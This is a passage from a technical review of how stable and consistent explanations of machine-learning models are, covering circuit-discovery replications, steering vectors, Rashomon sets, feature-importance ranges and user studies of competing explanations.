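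In their copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They generated three datasets for each condition and ran ACDC on each dataset for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

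In the largest model, most of the difference between circuits from different bands was noise from repeating the search. Those circuits had an average overlap of 0.37, which made them look specialized, but circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.39.

The researchers then tested what the circuits do:

1. They ran each circuit on a different dataset from the same band. Its accuracy was 99.0 to 101.7 percent of what it had been on its own dataset, on average for each model.
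2. They took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuit and added them to the edges common to all five conditions. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the band where ACDC had found the edges.
3. They kept only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, these recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance.
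4. They copied the model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 percent of the time.

The threshold of "at least three" matters because edges found in all five conditions recovered 71 percent of circuit accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest. A rule that requires unanimity, like Bolasso, would have discarded most of the working mechanism in the largest model.

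A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two different rules. The first token of the prompt signaled whether to copy from the prompt or look up a memorized answer. In six networks, direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

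A smaller replication on verb agreement, which used another 75 circuits, again found that circuit structure varied and that edges specific to one condition helped about equally in the other conditions.

Removing a copying circuit and leaving everything else in place reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44 percent for the rest. In the four-feature model, removing {a,b} leaves {c,d}, which still gives a yes, but no comparable alternative remained in the Pythia models. Their alternative circuits are therefore probably variations around shared, indispensable edges and not separate routes. Makou and colleagues say that their data fit a model with several independent pathways but do not demonstrate one, and that researchers would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way to find out.

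### Similar steering vectors from different edges

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to steer a model, which means suppressing a behaviour such as toxicity by adding a vector to the model's internal state while it generates text. The circuits link features, directions in the internal state that each correspond roughly to one concept. For every layer, the steering vector is the average direction of the features in the circuit.

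They drew two samples of prompts for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and repeated the procedure on each. For toxicity, the edges overlapped by 0.77 and the steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), the edges overlapped by only 0.58, but the steering vectors had a similarity of 0.97. The reduction in each behaviour was also nearly the same in both runs.

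Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, which makes the vector insensitive to exactly which edges enter the circuit. The explanation is reasonable, but two samples are very few, and the stability depends on the contrast prompts. When the researchers kept the sycophancy prompts but drew new contrast prompts of the same kind, the new vector's similarity to the original was 0.45, and the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. With ordinary web text as the contrast, the method found nothing useful.

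Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of a similar mechanism. In one comparison on Gemma, the full method reduced toxicity by 0.075, and a version that replaced the learned features with random directions reduced it by 0.062. So two circuits can have the same effect on toxicity without having much in common. The random version failed on sycophancy, which makes sycophancy a stricter test.

### Why the two studies seem to clash

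Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits carry out the same computation. Mahale cites that result as the strongest objection to the flip-rate study and rejects it for GPT-2, because the circuits there were not right on the same examples. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

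If two circuits are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 90.5 percent of examples and have a kappa of 0. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce, and had a kappa of 0.015.

The studies differ in nearly every respect:

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
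| Task | Name prediction | Copying, then verb agreement |
| What changed | Objective, ablation, metric and four other choices | The words in the prompts |
| Search method | Gradient-based (EAP family) | ACDC |
| Circuit size | 10 to 10,000 edges | About 400 to 4,000 edges for copying |
| Main test of sameness | Same statement, same examples right | Works equally well on other inputs |

The most important difference is probably circuit quality. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy at the low end was 51 percent, about chance for a choice between two names. Circuits with chance accuracy will disagree on individual examples whatever the model does. Makou and colleagues' circuits kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. EAP-IG circuits of the same sizes reached only 2 to 15 percent accuracy in those models, so the choice of search method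 could account for much of the gap. Low quality can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mahale's kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where accuracy reached 95 percent.

The prompts may explain more of the low agreement. Each of Mahale's seeds selects different prompts, and Mahale does not report whether paired circuits were scored on the same ones. If they were not, kappa would compare answers to different prompts and would be near zero even for identical circuits. If only pairs with the same seed and prompt variant (about a tenth of all pairs) shared their prompts, a kappa of roughly 0.15 among those pairs could shrink to 0.015 overall.

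Makou and colleagues' circuits also had a kappa near zero when they came from the same band, and 0.15 to 0.27 when they came from different bands. Same-band circuits were built for the same kind of input, and they probably agree less because the pairs come from different datasets, with different test prompts. A near-zero kappa can occur even among circuits that pass every transfer test, so Mahale's value cannot establish by itself that the mechanisms differ. The values for different bands are not high either, so even the circuits that Makou and colleagues call interchangeable make partly different mistakes.

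The studies also measure different things. A transfer test checks whether a circuit still performs the task, while Mahale's statements describe where in the network the task is performed. Two circuits could share an essential core and still get different labels because of the edges around it. The computation would then be the same, but a colleague could contradict an auditor who wrote "early layers".

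### An experiment that could decide

A first step, requiring no new searches, could be to run Mahale's program on the 75 copying circuits and count how often the statement about layers flips between datasets. If it rarely flips, Mahale's flips come mainly from the choice of settings. If it flips often, a statement about layers is unreliable even for circuits that work equally well.

The full experiment would run both ACDC and the gradient-based methods on one model and one task, varying the settings as Mahale did. Pythia-160m is a natural choice because Makou and colleagues have already studied it and Mahale plans to. The planned replication alone would not be enough, because it keeps Mahale's task and search methods.

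The researchers would keep only circuits that recover most of the model's accuracy, compare circuits of similar size, and score them all on the same held-out prompts. These should include hard prompts, because kappa is uninformative when circuits make very few errors. Under these conditions, a kappa near zero would support Mahale's reading, and a high kappa would support that of Makou and colleagues.

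They would then take pairs of circuits with little overlap and remove the edges found only in one circuit, then those found only in the other, then both groups together. If the model still performs the task after either group is removed but fails when both are, it has two ways to perform the task, as in the four-feature model. If it still performs the task with both groups removed, the edges unique to each circuit are unnecessary, and the model relies on the edges the circuits share.

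## Near-optimal models and the range of feature importance

A second model trained on the same data may predict just as well but rely on different features. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same incident. His simplest example is choosing 5 variables out of 30 for a linear formula. There are 142,506 possible choices, and he notes that many may come within 1 percent of the lowest error. Only two of the three such formulas he sketches have any variables in common, and they share just one.

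Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, each time with new random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He attributed instability to the existence of many models with nearly the same error, because a slight change in the data then makes the search switch from one to another. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restates his conclusion that analysts cannot determine which model generated the data.

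### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as

R(ε) = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(f_ref) + ε}

where F is a class of models, such as all linear formulas, f_ref is a reference model and ε is the tolerance. Many later papers use the best model in the class as the reference. Fisher and colleagues prefer one fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict how severe an injury is, because nobody knows which model is truly best.

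They then measure how much each model relies on a feature:

model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / normal error

Scrambling a feature means giving each record the feature's value from another record, so the feature no longer carries any information about the outcome. A reliance of 1 means scrambling the feature leaves the model's error unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means the error doubles.

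Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among models in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and analysts can drop it with little loss in performance. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature.

### An example with two correlated features

Suppose y = x1 + x2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the two features each have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The best linear formula has coefficients (1,1) and an average squared error of 1.

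Now shift weight from x2 to x1, so that the coefficients become (1 + t, 1 − t). Each prediction changes by t(x1 − x2). The variance of x1 − x2 is 2(1 − 0.95) = 0.1, so the extra squared error is

2t²(1 − 0.95) = 0.1t²

With a tolerance of 0.1, t can be anything from −1 to 1, so the coefficients can move from (1,1) as far as (2,0) or (0,2).

| Coefficients | Squared error | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
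|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| (2,0) | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| (0,2) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 8.1 |

These are also the extremes for the whole Rashomon set, so each feature has a model class reliance of 1.0 to 8.1. A good model can ignore x1 or depend on it entirely. At any tolerance above zero, some models in the set rely most on x1 and others rely most on x2, which is the condition behind the attribution impossibility.

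The data constrain the two features much more tightly together than individually. The sum of the coefficients stays between 1.68 and 2.32 across the set. If we scramble x1 and x2 as a pair, every model has a reliance between 7.0 and 9.3. An analyst could therefore report with confidence that good models rely on the pair, but not how they divide the weight between the two features.

A common shortcut for measuring a feature's importance is to drop it, retrain and see how much the error rises. Without x1, the best formula is 1.95 × x2, with an error of 1.0975. The small increase suggests that x1 hardly matters, yet the model (2,0) uses only x1. Fisher and colleagues object that this test compares two models and so does not measure how much either relies on the feature.

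### Adding bootstrap resampling

The Rashomon set also depends on the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial dataset of 124 records and computed the Rashomon set for each. The sets ranged from ten models to more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no reliance, so some good models did not have to rely on it. In another sample, its importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model seemed to rely on it.

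Their remedy is to combine the samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample.
2. Find every model whose loss on that sample is within the tolerance of the best.
3. For each value k, compute the share of these models that give the feature an importance of at most k.
4. Repeat, and average the shares over all samples.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the Rashomon importance distribution because it accounts for both the choice of model and reasonable changes in the data.

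A distribution also shows how common each value in the range is. In the example above, the coefficient of x1 ranges from about 0 to about 2. But if all models in the set are weighted equally, about 60 percent have a coefficient between 0.5 and 1.5, so most good models use both features.

Counting models equally is a choice, and if a class contains many near-copies of one decision tree, that tree's features will dominate the distribution. Every bootstrap sample also has the same weight, so one model in a set of ten has as much influence as a thousand models in a set of ten thousand.

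Donnelly and colleagues must also assume that models with nearly the right loss have nearly the right importances before they can draw conclusions about the process that generated the data. This assumption fails when two features are identical, because 2 × x1 then predicts exactly as well as x1 + x2 without using x2.

### Enumeration, sampling and retraining

Programs can list an entire Rashomon set only for simple model classes. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) names generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature, and decision trees. For rule lists and neural networks, researchers have only samples of the set.

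Enumeration misses any model outside the class. For instance, a class of one-feature formulas contains 1.95 × x1 and 1.95 × x2, which tie for best, but not the true formula. Sampling can cover larger classes but may miss rare models at the extremes, so the range of feature importance in a sample is usually too narrow.

Retraining finds only the models that a training procedure tends to reach. Ordinary least squares has a single solution, so retraining on the same data with 100 different seeds would return the same coefficients every time, even though (2,0) is also within the tolerance. Searching directly for the models with the lowest and highest reliance avoids this problem. Fisher and colleagues can do this for linear and some more flexible models, but they describe it as an open problem for neural networks.

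### How explanations vary between retrained models

Because of these limits, most studies of neural networks rely on retraining. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers with ten seeds and found that 40 to 60 percent of the most important units, such as words, differed between seeds on average. Averaging the weights during training cut the variation in performance by 72 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

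Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained the French language model CamemBERT with 200 seeds to distinguish opinion articles from news. Among models with similar accuracy, word importance scores correlated at only 0.12 to 0.18 for one text and 0.34 to 0.47 for another. A simpler model, a logistic regression on 19 text features, always gave the same explanation because its training has a unique solution. As with least squares, a unique solution does not rule out other formulas that predict about as well.

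Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the data, and dropout, which switches off neurons at random. They trained 100 networks for each source and another 100 with all three varying, and repeated this for five datasets and four batch sizes.

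On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the smallest Rashomon sets but the most disagreement, in both predictions and explanations. The measure of disagreement in predictions was the share of inputs on which at least two models differ. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree, even though adding models to a set can never lower this share. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the share reached about 50 percent, although the networks' average accuracies were all around 86 percent.

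Models can also weight features differently and still make the same predictions for most people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using data on 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models within 1 percent of the best objective value their solver had found. The coefficients varied widely, but two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for 91 percent of people in the test data. All 78 models gave the same prediction in nearly 70 percent of cases, and the remaining cases were mostly close to the decision threshold.

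That agreement was not inevitable, since by Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models with an average error of 35 percent could agree as little as 54 percent of the time. But the researchers acknowledge that these models may have been more alike than a random selection from the Rashomon set, because they all had similarly small gaps in error rates between groups and no coefficient could count a worse record in someone's favor.

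For disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score any of the models assigns. Compared with risk-scoring models trained without the search for smaller gaps between groups, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43 to 28 percent, but raised the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17 to 31 percent.

### Disagreement that comes from the measurement

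Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, reported much stronger disagreement in a driving task, where models had to identify which object in a scene caused a car's action. They trained 100 boosted-tree models and 116 graph neural networks. All of the boosted-tree models and 32 of the graph networks came within 5 percent of the best. The team then ranked more than 40 features by importance for each scene.

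Their measure of agreement was Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically. It averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the networks. Random rankings by 32 models would average 0.03, so the networks barely agreed. For correct predictions alone, the values rose to 0.40 and 0.14. The increase for the networks may be an artefact. If only a few networks were right about a scene, there were few rankings to compare, and seven random rankings would average 0.14.

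The trees' agreement on the most influential features, a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9, is weak evidence that they shared the same main reasons, because this version of kappa appears to set chance agreement at one half. If so, two models that each picked one of 42 features at random would score 0.91, since they would agree that nearly all the other features are unimportant.

Even real disagreement between explanations may come from the explanation method. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this by changing inputs and checking whether the predictions responded as the explanations implied. This approach, called metamorphic testing, does not require a known correct explanation. They trained 85 models to predict house prices and another 85 to predict wine quality, then kept those with a squared error within 15 percent of the best. This left 16 models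 for house prices and 27 for wine quality. The table shows how often each expected relation failed.

| Expected relation | Houses: SHAP | Houses: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature has more effect than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
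| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Changing a feature with almost no importance has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their importances | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation is the most relevant to the Rashomon effect. If the explanations were unrelated to the models' behaviour, each model would respond more to its own top feature half the time, and both would do so a quarter of the time. The relation would then fail in 75 percent of cases, close to the 66 to 76 percent the researchers found. They conclude that such differences often come from the explainer. Rerunning SHAP on one fixed model also produced different top features, which fits this conclusion.

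LIME almost always ranked the same feature highest for the wine models. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether the models work alike or LIME is insensitive to their differences.

### The same idea for one fixed model

For a single trained model, we can define a set of near-optimal explanations in the same way:

E(ε) = {e : score(e) ≥ best score found − ε}

The model, input, objective and size limit stay fixed. The counterpart of model class reliance is the summary already used for decision trees, which lists the features that appear in every explanation and those that appear in at least one.

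In the linear example, too, the best explanation can differ between models or be tied within one model. For an input with x1 = x2 = 1 and omitted features set to 0, the best one-feature explanation is {x1} under the model (2,0) and {x2} under (0,2), while {x1} and {x2} tie under (1,1).

### How to choose the tolerance

A small change in the tolerance can reverse a conclusion. In the linear example, the best model that ignores x1 has an extra error of 0.0975, so "every good model uses x1" is true at a tolerance of 0.09 and false at 0.1. The range of coefficients shrinks only with the square root of the tolerance, so cutting the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 narrows the range for x1 from about 0–2 to about 0.68–1.32.

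Researchers have chosen tolerances in several ways:

- **A percentage of the best loss.** The 2025 driving study used 5 percent and the 2026 study of houses and wine used 15 percent. The same percentage can mean very different things. An extra error of 0.1 is 10 percent of the best error if the noise has variance 1, but 100 percent if it has variance 0.1. Percentages also fail for explanations with a perfect sufficiency score of 0, since any percentage of 0 is 0.
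- **A significance test.** Bogaert and colleagues treated models as equivalent if their accuracies did not differ significantly. By their formula, with 1,000 test articles and an accuracy of about 96 percent, this allows a difference of 1.2 percentage points. With 10,000 articles it would allow only 0.4, so collecting more test data would shrink the set without any change in the models.
- **A plateau.** For the house prices, the number of accepted models stayed at 16 from a tolerance of about 10 percent upwards, which Spieker and colleagues took as a reason to choose 15. But the plateau reflects a gap in their list of 85 candidates. The full set of linear formulas in the example above has no such gap.
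- **Several values.** Apicella and colleagues reported results for ten tolerances from 0.001 to 0.03. The lowest is very strict: on a test set of 1,000 records, it allows one more mistake than the best model makes.

Average disagreement has often depended little on the tolerance. For the image datasets, Apicella and colleagues found almost the same overlap between explanations at every tolerance. In the CamemBERT study, the correlation for the first text was 0.15 among all 200 models and 0.18 among the 50 most accurate. However, the range from lowest to highest importance can widen but not narrow as more models enter the set. The choice of tolerance can therefore affect the ranges a study reports even when it has little effect on the averages.

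The most useful number is often the tolerance at which a conclusion stops being true, such as 0.0975 for the claim about x1. Readers can then judge whether a loss of that size matters for their purpose. For explanations scored on a sample of inputs, the tolerance should be large enough to cover the sampling error in the difference between two scores. A longer search may find a better explanation, and some explanations near the limit will then no longer qualify.

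### A different definition for explanations written by language models

In July 2026, Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proposed a "Rashomon Explanation" set whose members are written in ordinary language. One language-model agent writes an explanation of the patterns in a table of data, a second uses it to predict outcomes, and a third revises the prompts to bring explanations and predictions into line. An explanation E belongs to the set if it meets two conditions:

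- its distance from the ground-truth explanation is at most θ
- a model that receives E as part of its input predicts nearly as well as the best model

The ground truth here is the real relationship between features and outcomes. Nobody knows it for most real data, so the first condition usually can't be checked directly. That condition also limits how much explanations in the set can disagree. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, two explanations within θ of the truth are within 2θ of each other. Explanations as different as {a,b} and {c,d} could both belong to the set only if θ were large, whereas a set based on near-equal scores is meant to include such pairs.

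Li's proof that the set is not empty assumes that a badly wrong explanation cannot lead to a near-optimal model. With correlated features, this assumption may rule out few wrong explanations. The explanation "y is twice x1" misdescribes the formula in the linear example but adds only 0.1 to the squared error, and it would add nothing if the two features were identical.

In one test, Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and asked GPT-4o to predict them. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 5.97 points without an explanation, 3.36 with an explanation containing 10 percent noise, and 0.81 with the correct explanation. This shows that a good description of the data helps a language model make predictions, but not why a model already in use made a particular decision. Li distinguishes claims about a fitted model, a sample, a population and a cause, and uses the set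 mainly to support claims about the population.

### When an auditor needs the set of models

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the model (2,0) and refuses one of them. To explain the refusal, an auditor needs only the near-optimal explanations of that model, not those of a model such as (0,2) that a different lender might have used.

The Rashomon set matters for deciding whether the lender should have chosen another model. If x1 is a proxy for a protected characteristic, the lender could have avoided using it by choosing (0,2), which increases squared error by 0.1. Singh and Castillo address this kind of question by searching for models with smaller differences in error rates between groups.

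Regular retraining is another reason to look beyond the current model, because a statement such as "income is the main factor" may no longer be true after the next retraining. To check for this, the auditor needs to examine only the models that the lender's own training procedure is likely to produce. Rerunning that procedure many times is therefore suitable, even though it misses much of the full Rashomon set.

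An auditor without access to the model may have to study substitutes. Fisher and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts reoffending. They looked for models that predicted the COMPAS scores well and measured how much those models relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors. Their argument requires at least one good substitute to rely on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, but COMPAS itself need not be in their class of models.

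Running the deployed model on chosen inputs removes much of this uncertainty. The models with coefficients (1,1), (2,0) and (0,2) are hard to tell apart on ordinary data because x1 and x2 are usually similar. But when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the models output 0, 2 and −2.

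## How people use several competing explanations

When a search finds several good explanations, someone has to decide how to use them. User studies mostly measure whether explanations help people predict the model better or trust it more, but an auditor needs them to lead to a correct finding about the system, such as that a classifier is biased.

The first two outcomes often diverge. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites comparative work in which people's sense that a system was explainable correlated strongly with their trust in it but only modestly with their accuracy on the task. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reviews experiments on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would reverse the decision. In one experiment, these explanations raised satisfaction and trust without significantly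 improving people's predictions. In another, by Wang and Yin, they improved predictions without reliably raising confidence.

### How data scientists choose

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the standard study of disagreement between explanations, reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. All of them used tools such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into disagreement between methods.

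Most of them look at the top five to ten features. They said two methods disagree when they pick different top features, rank them differently or give the same feature opposite effects. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

All but one thought the importance values were not comparable, because LIME and SHAP define importance differently, but still wanted the rankings to agree. It isn't obvious that the rankings should agree, since two sound scores can favor different features, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do in the four-feature model.

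Krishna and colleagues also measured the disagreement between six methods. They used enough samples that adding more would hardly change each explanation, so the differences came mainly from the methods, not from random seeds. For a news classifier, they compared the 11 most important words in each sentence. For most pairs of methods, less than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both lists. The top-five lists for a model that predicts reoffending agreed more, but that model has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists share 3.6 on average.

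To find out how people choose, the researchers ran a separate online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions that a defendant was likely to reoffend. Participants who thought the two explanations in a pair disagreed said which one to rely on, or that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, in 66.7 percent of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0 percent.

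They gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method is better in general, for example because its theory is sounder or its paper more recent (33 percent).
- One explanation fits intuition better (32 percent).
- LIME and SHAP are the right tools for data in tables (23 percent).

The first and third reasons do not depend on the explanations on the screen. The second does, but relying on it is risky in an audit, because the explanation that reveals a fault may well be the surprising one. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and said this could be a sign of biased data. An auditor would want to follow up that explanation first, but participants rarely chose the method that produced it.

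The paper's best-known figure is that 86 percent of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations. It comes from the 14 participants who said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules, five had no answer, and two suggested measuring fidelity. These practitioners had no common procedure, but the study can't show how often their choices were wrong, because they could not test the model and the questions had no right answers.

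### Several image regions in one display

Shitole and colleagues used questions with right answers to test whether showing people several explanations helps them predict an image classifier's behavior. The display, called a structured attention graph, starts with up to three regions of the image, each enough by itself to keep the classifier's confidence high. Below each region, the graph shows smaller versions with one more patch removed, along with the confidence that remains.

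Sixty engineering students took part, in three groups. One group used the graphs, and the other two used ordinary heat maps, made with Grad-CAM for one group and I-GOS for the other. For each of ten images, the students saw two copies with different parts covered and had to say which copy the classifier would be more likely to give the same label as the original. They answered once without the explanation and once with it.

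Students answered an average of 8.6 of the 10 questions correctly with the graphs, 5.3 with the Grad-CAM heat maps and 5.4 with the I-GOS heat maps. Guessing would give 5, so if each group had about 20 students, neither heat-map score is reliably better than guessing. Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while students with heat maps were about equally confident either way.

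The graphs took longer to read. The paper plots the response times but doesn't state the averages, so the extra time per question is hard to compare with the gain of about three correct answers in ten. Shitole and colleagues consider the extra time justified but list it as a weakness of the method.

The four-feature model shows why several explanations can help with this kind of question. Suppose one copy of the input is missing a and b, and another is missing a and c. A heat map that gives all four features equal weight offers no reason to prefer either copy. Someone who has seen only {a,b} would probably prefer the second copy, because it still has b, and would be wrong. Someone who has seen {a,b} and {c,d} can work out that the first copy still gets a yes and the second does not.

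Students benefited less from a plain list of explanations than from the full display. Shitole and colleagues recruited 40 more students to test two reduced versions of the display, and scores were significantly lower with both. The first version showed only the sufficient regions, without the graph below them, and students read it faster. The second kept the graph but dropped a feature that highlighted the relevant parts when a student clicked on an answer. Scores with this version were still well above those for heat maps.

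The comparison with heat maps probably overstates the value of having several explanations. The graph shows the classifier's confidence after patches are removed, and the questions are about almost the same thing, but a heat map doesn't include those numbers. A better control would be a graph that starts from a single region, with the same confidence figures and highlighting. Comparing it with a graph that starts from three regions would isolate the effect of having several explanations.

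### Recent experiments

Few experiments have followed this up. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the same decisions to compare one explanation, several equally good explanations, and a summary with uncertainty. The closest recent experiments vary a related factor.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people arguments on both sides. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, 25 per group, and showed each of them eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged each answer and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

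| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so their figures don't quite support "only". The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so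 the drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance.

The two-sided format may have lowered accuracy among participants who said they knew the answer immediately. Their judgments were correct 80.0 percent of the time with the answer alone and 61.5 percent with both arguments. These figures rest on few judgments, because the researchers deliberately recruited people who could not solve most of the problems.

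The arguments also differ from the other explanations covered here because they concern whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it, and because another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterwards. Participants still rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for R1's own reasoning text. People's feeling that they understand is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

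Visible disagreement can make people more careful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, including wrong ones, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers. If conflict between two explanations has the same effect, showing both might keep people from accepting a bad decision. It could also lead them to reject a sound one, because a conflict between {a,b} and {c,d} doesn't indicate an error.

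A range can also summarize many explanations. Instead of stating that an applicant would have received the loan with an income of 42,000, a counterfactual might state that any income between 42,000 and 60,000 would have been enough. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only the interval version significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and only when people had all the information about the features. The single-value version showed a similar but non-significant trend, so the experiment is weak evidence that intervals work better than single values. Greater reliance is an improvement only if the AI is usually right.

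### Choosing a model for each user

Other researchers want people to explore whole sets of near-optimal models. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* argues that displaying these sets would let experts find faults and add constraints, which could matter greatly for high-stakes decisions. Jin describes two existing tools for this. TimberTrek displays decision trees, and GamChanger does something similar for generalized additive models.

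Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested a more automatic approach with 108 users. They trained 92 additive models that predicted demand for rental bikes about equally well. The models differed in whether they used weekday and wind speed, how many interactions between features they included, and how detailed their curves were. In the personalized group, an algorithm showed users one model at a time and used their responses to choose the next. A control group received no personalization.

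Users in the personalized group ended up with different models, but personalization had no significant effect on the quality of their insights or on how they perceived the models. Both groups reported a strong understanding. Having different models may be harmless for a manager planning bike rentals. In an audit, however, two reviewers could see different accounts of the same system, each feel that they understood it well, and have no reason to compare what they had seen.

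### Effects on trust

People respond to agreement among models. Elahi (2023), in *A User-Centric Exploration of Transparency, Explanations, and Trust*, asked participants to assess cars and then showed them predictions from a single model or from a group of five, sometimes with a LIME or SHAP explanation. How much the five models agreed significantly influenced what participants did, while the explanations had little effect on trust. However, models trained on the same data may agree because they share a mistake.

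Learning that equally good models disagree doesn't necessarily make people reject a system. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 Americans about eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumors and upgrading airline passengers. After rating a model's fairness, participants learned that a second model was equally good but disagreed with it in some cases. Their overall ratings did not change significantly. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points and ratings of whether the system was appropriate to use rose by 0.13.

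They did care about how the disagreement was resolved. When offered two options at a time, they chose a human expert 79.5 percent of the time that option was available and a random choice only 27.9 percent of the time. They also disliked using the first model's decision. These questions were about conflicting predictions, and people may feel differently about conflicting explanations of a single prediction. Giving the problem to an expert also helps only if the expert can solve it, and most of the 14 practitioners in Krishna and colleagues' study had only a rule of thumb or no method.

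Information about uncertainty can lower confidence without improving decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast came with its uncertainty, and adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. Confidence had no significant relationship with task performance, so the drop was not evidence of worse decisions. The study dealt with uncertainty about the forecast, not about which explanation was correct.

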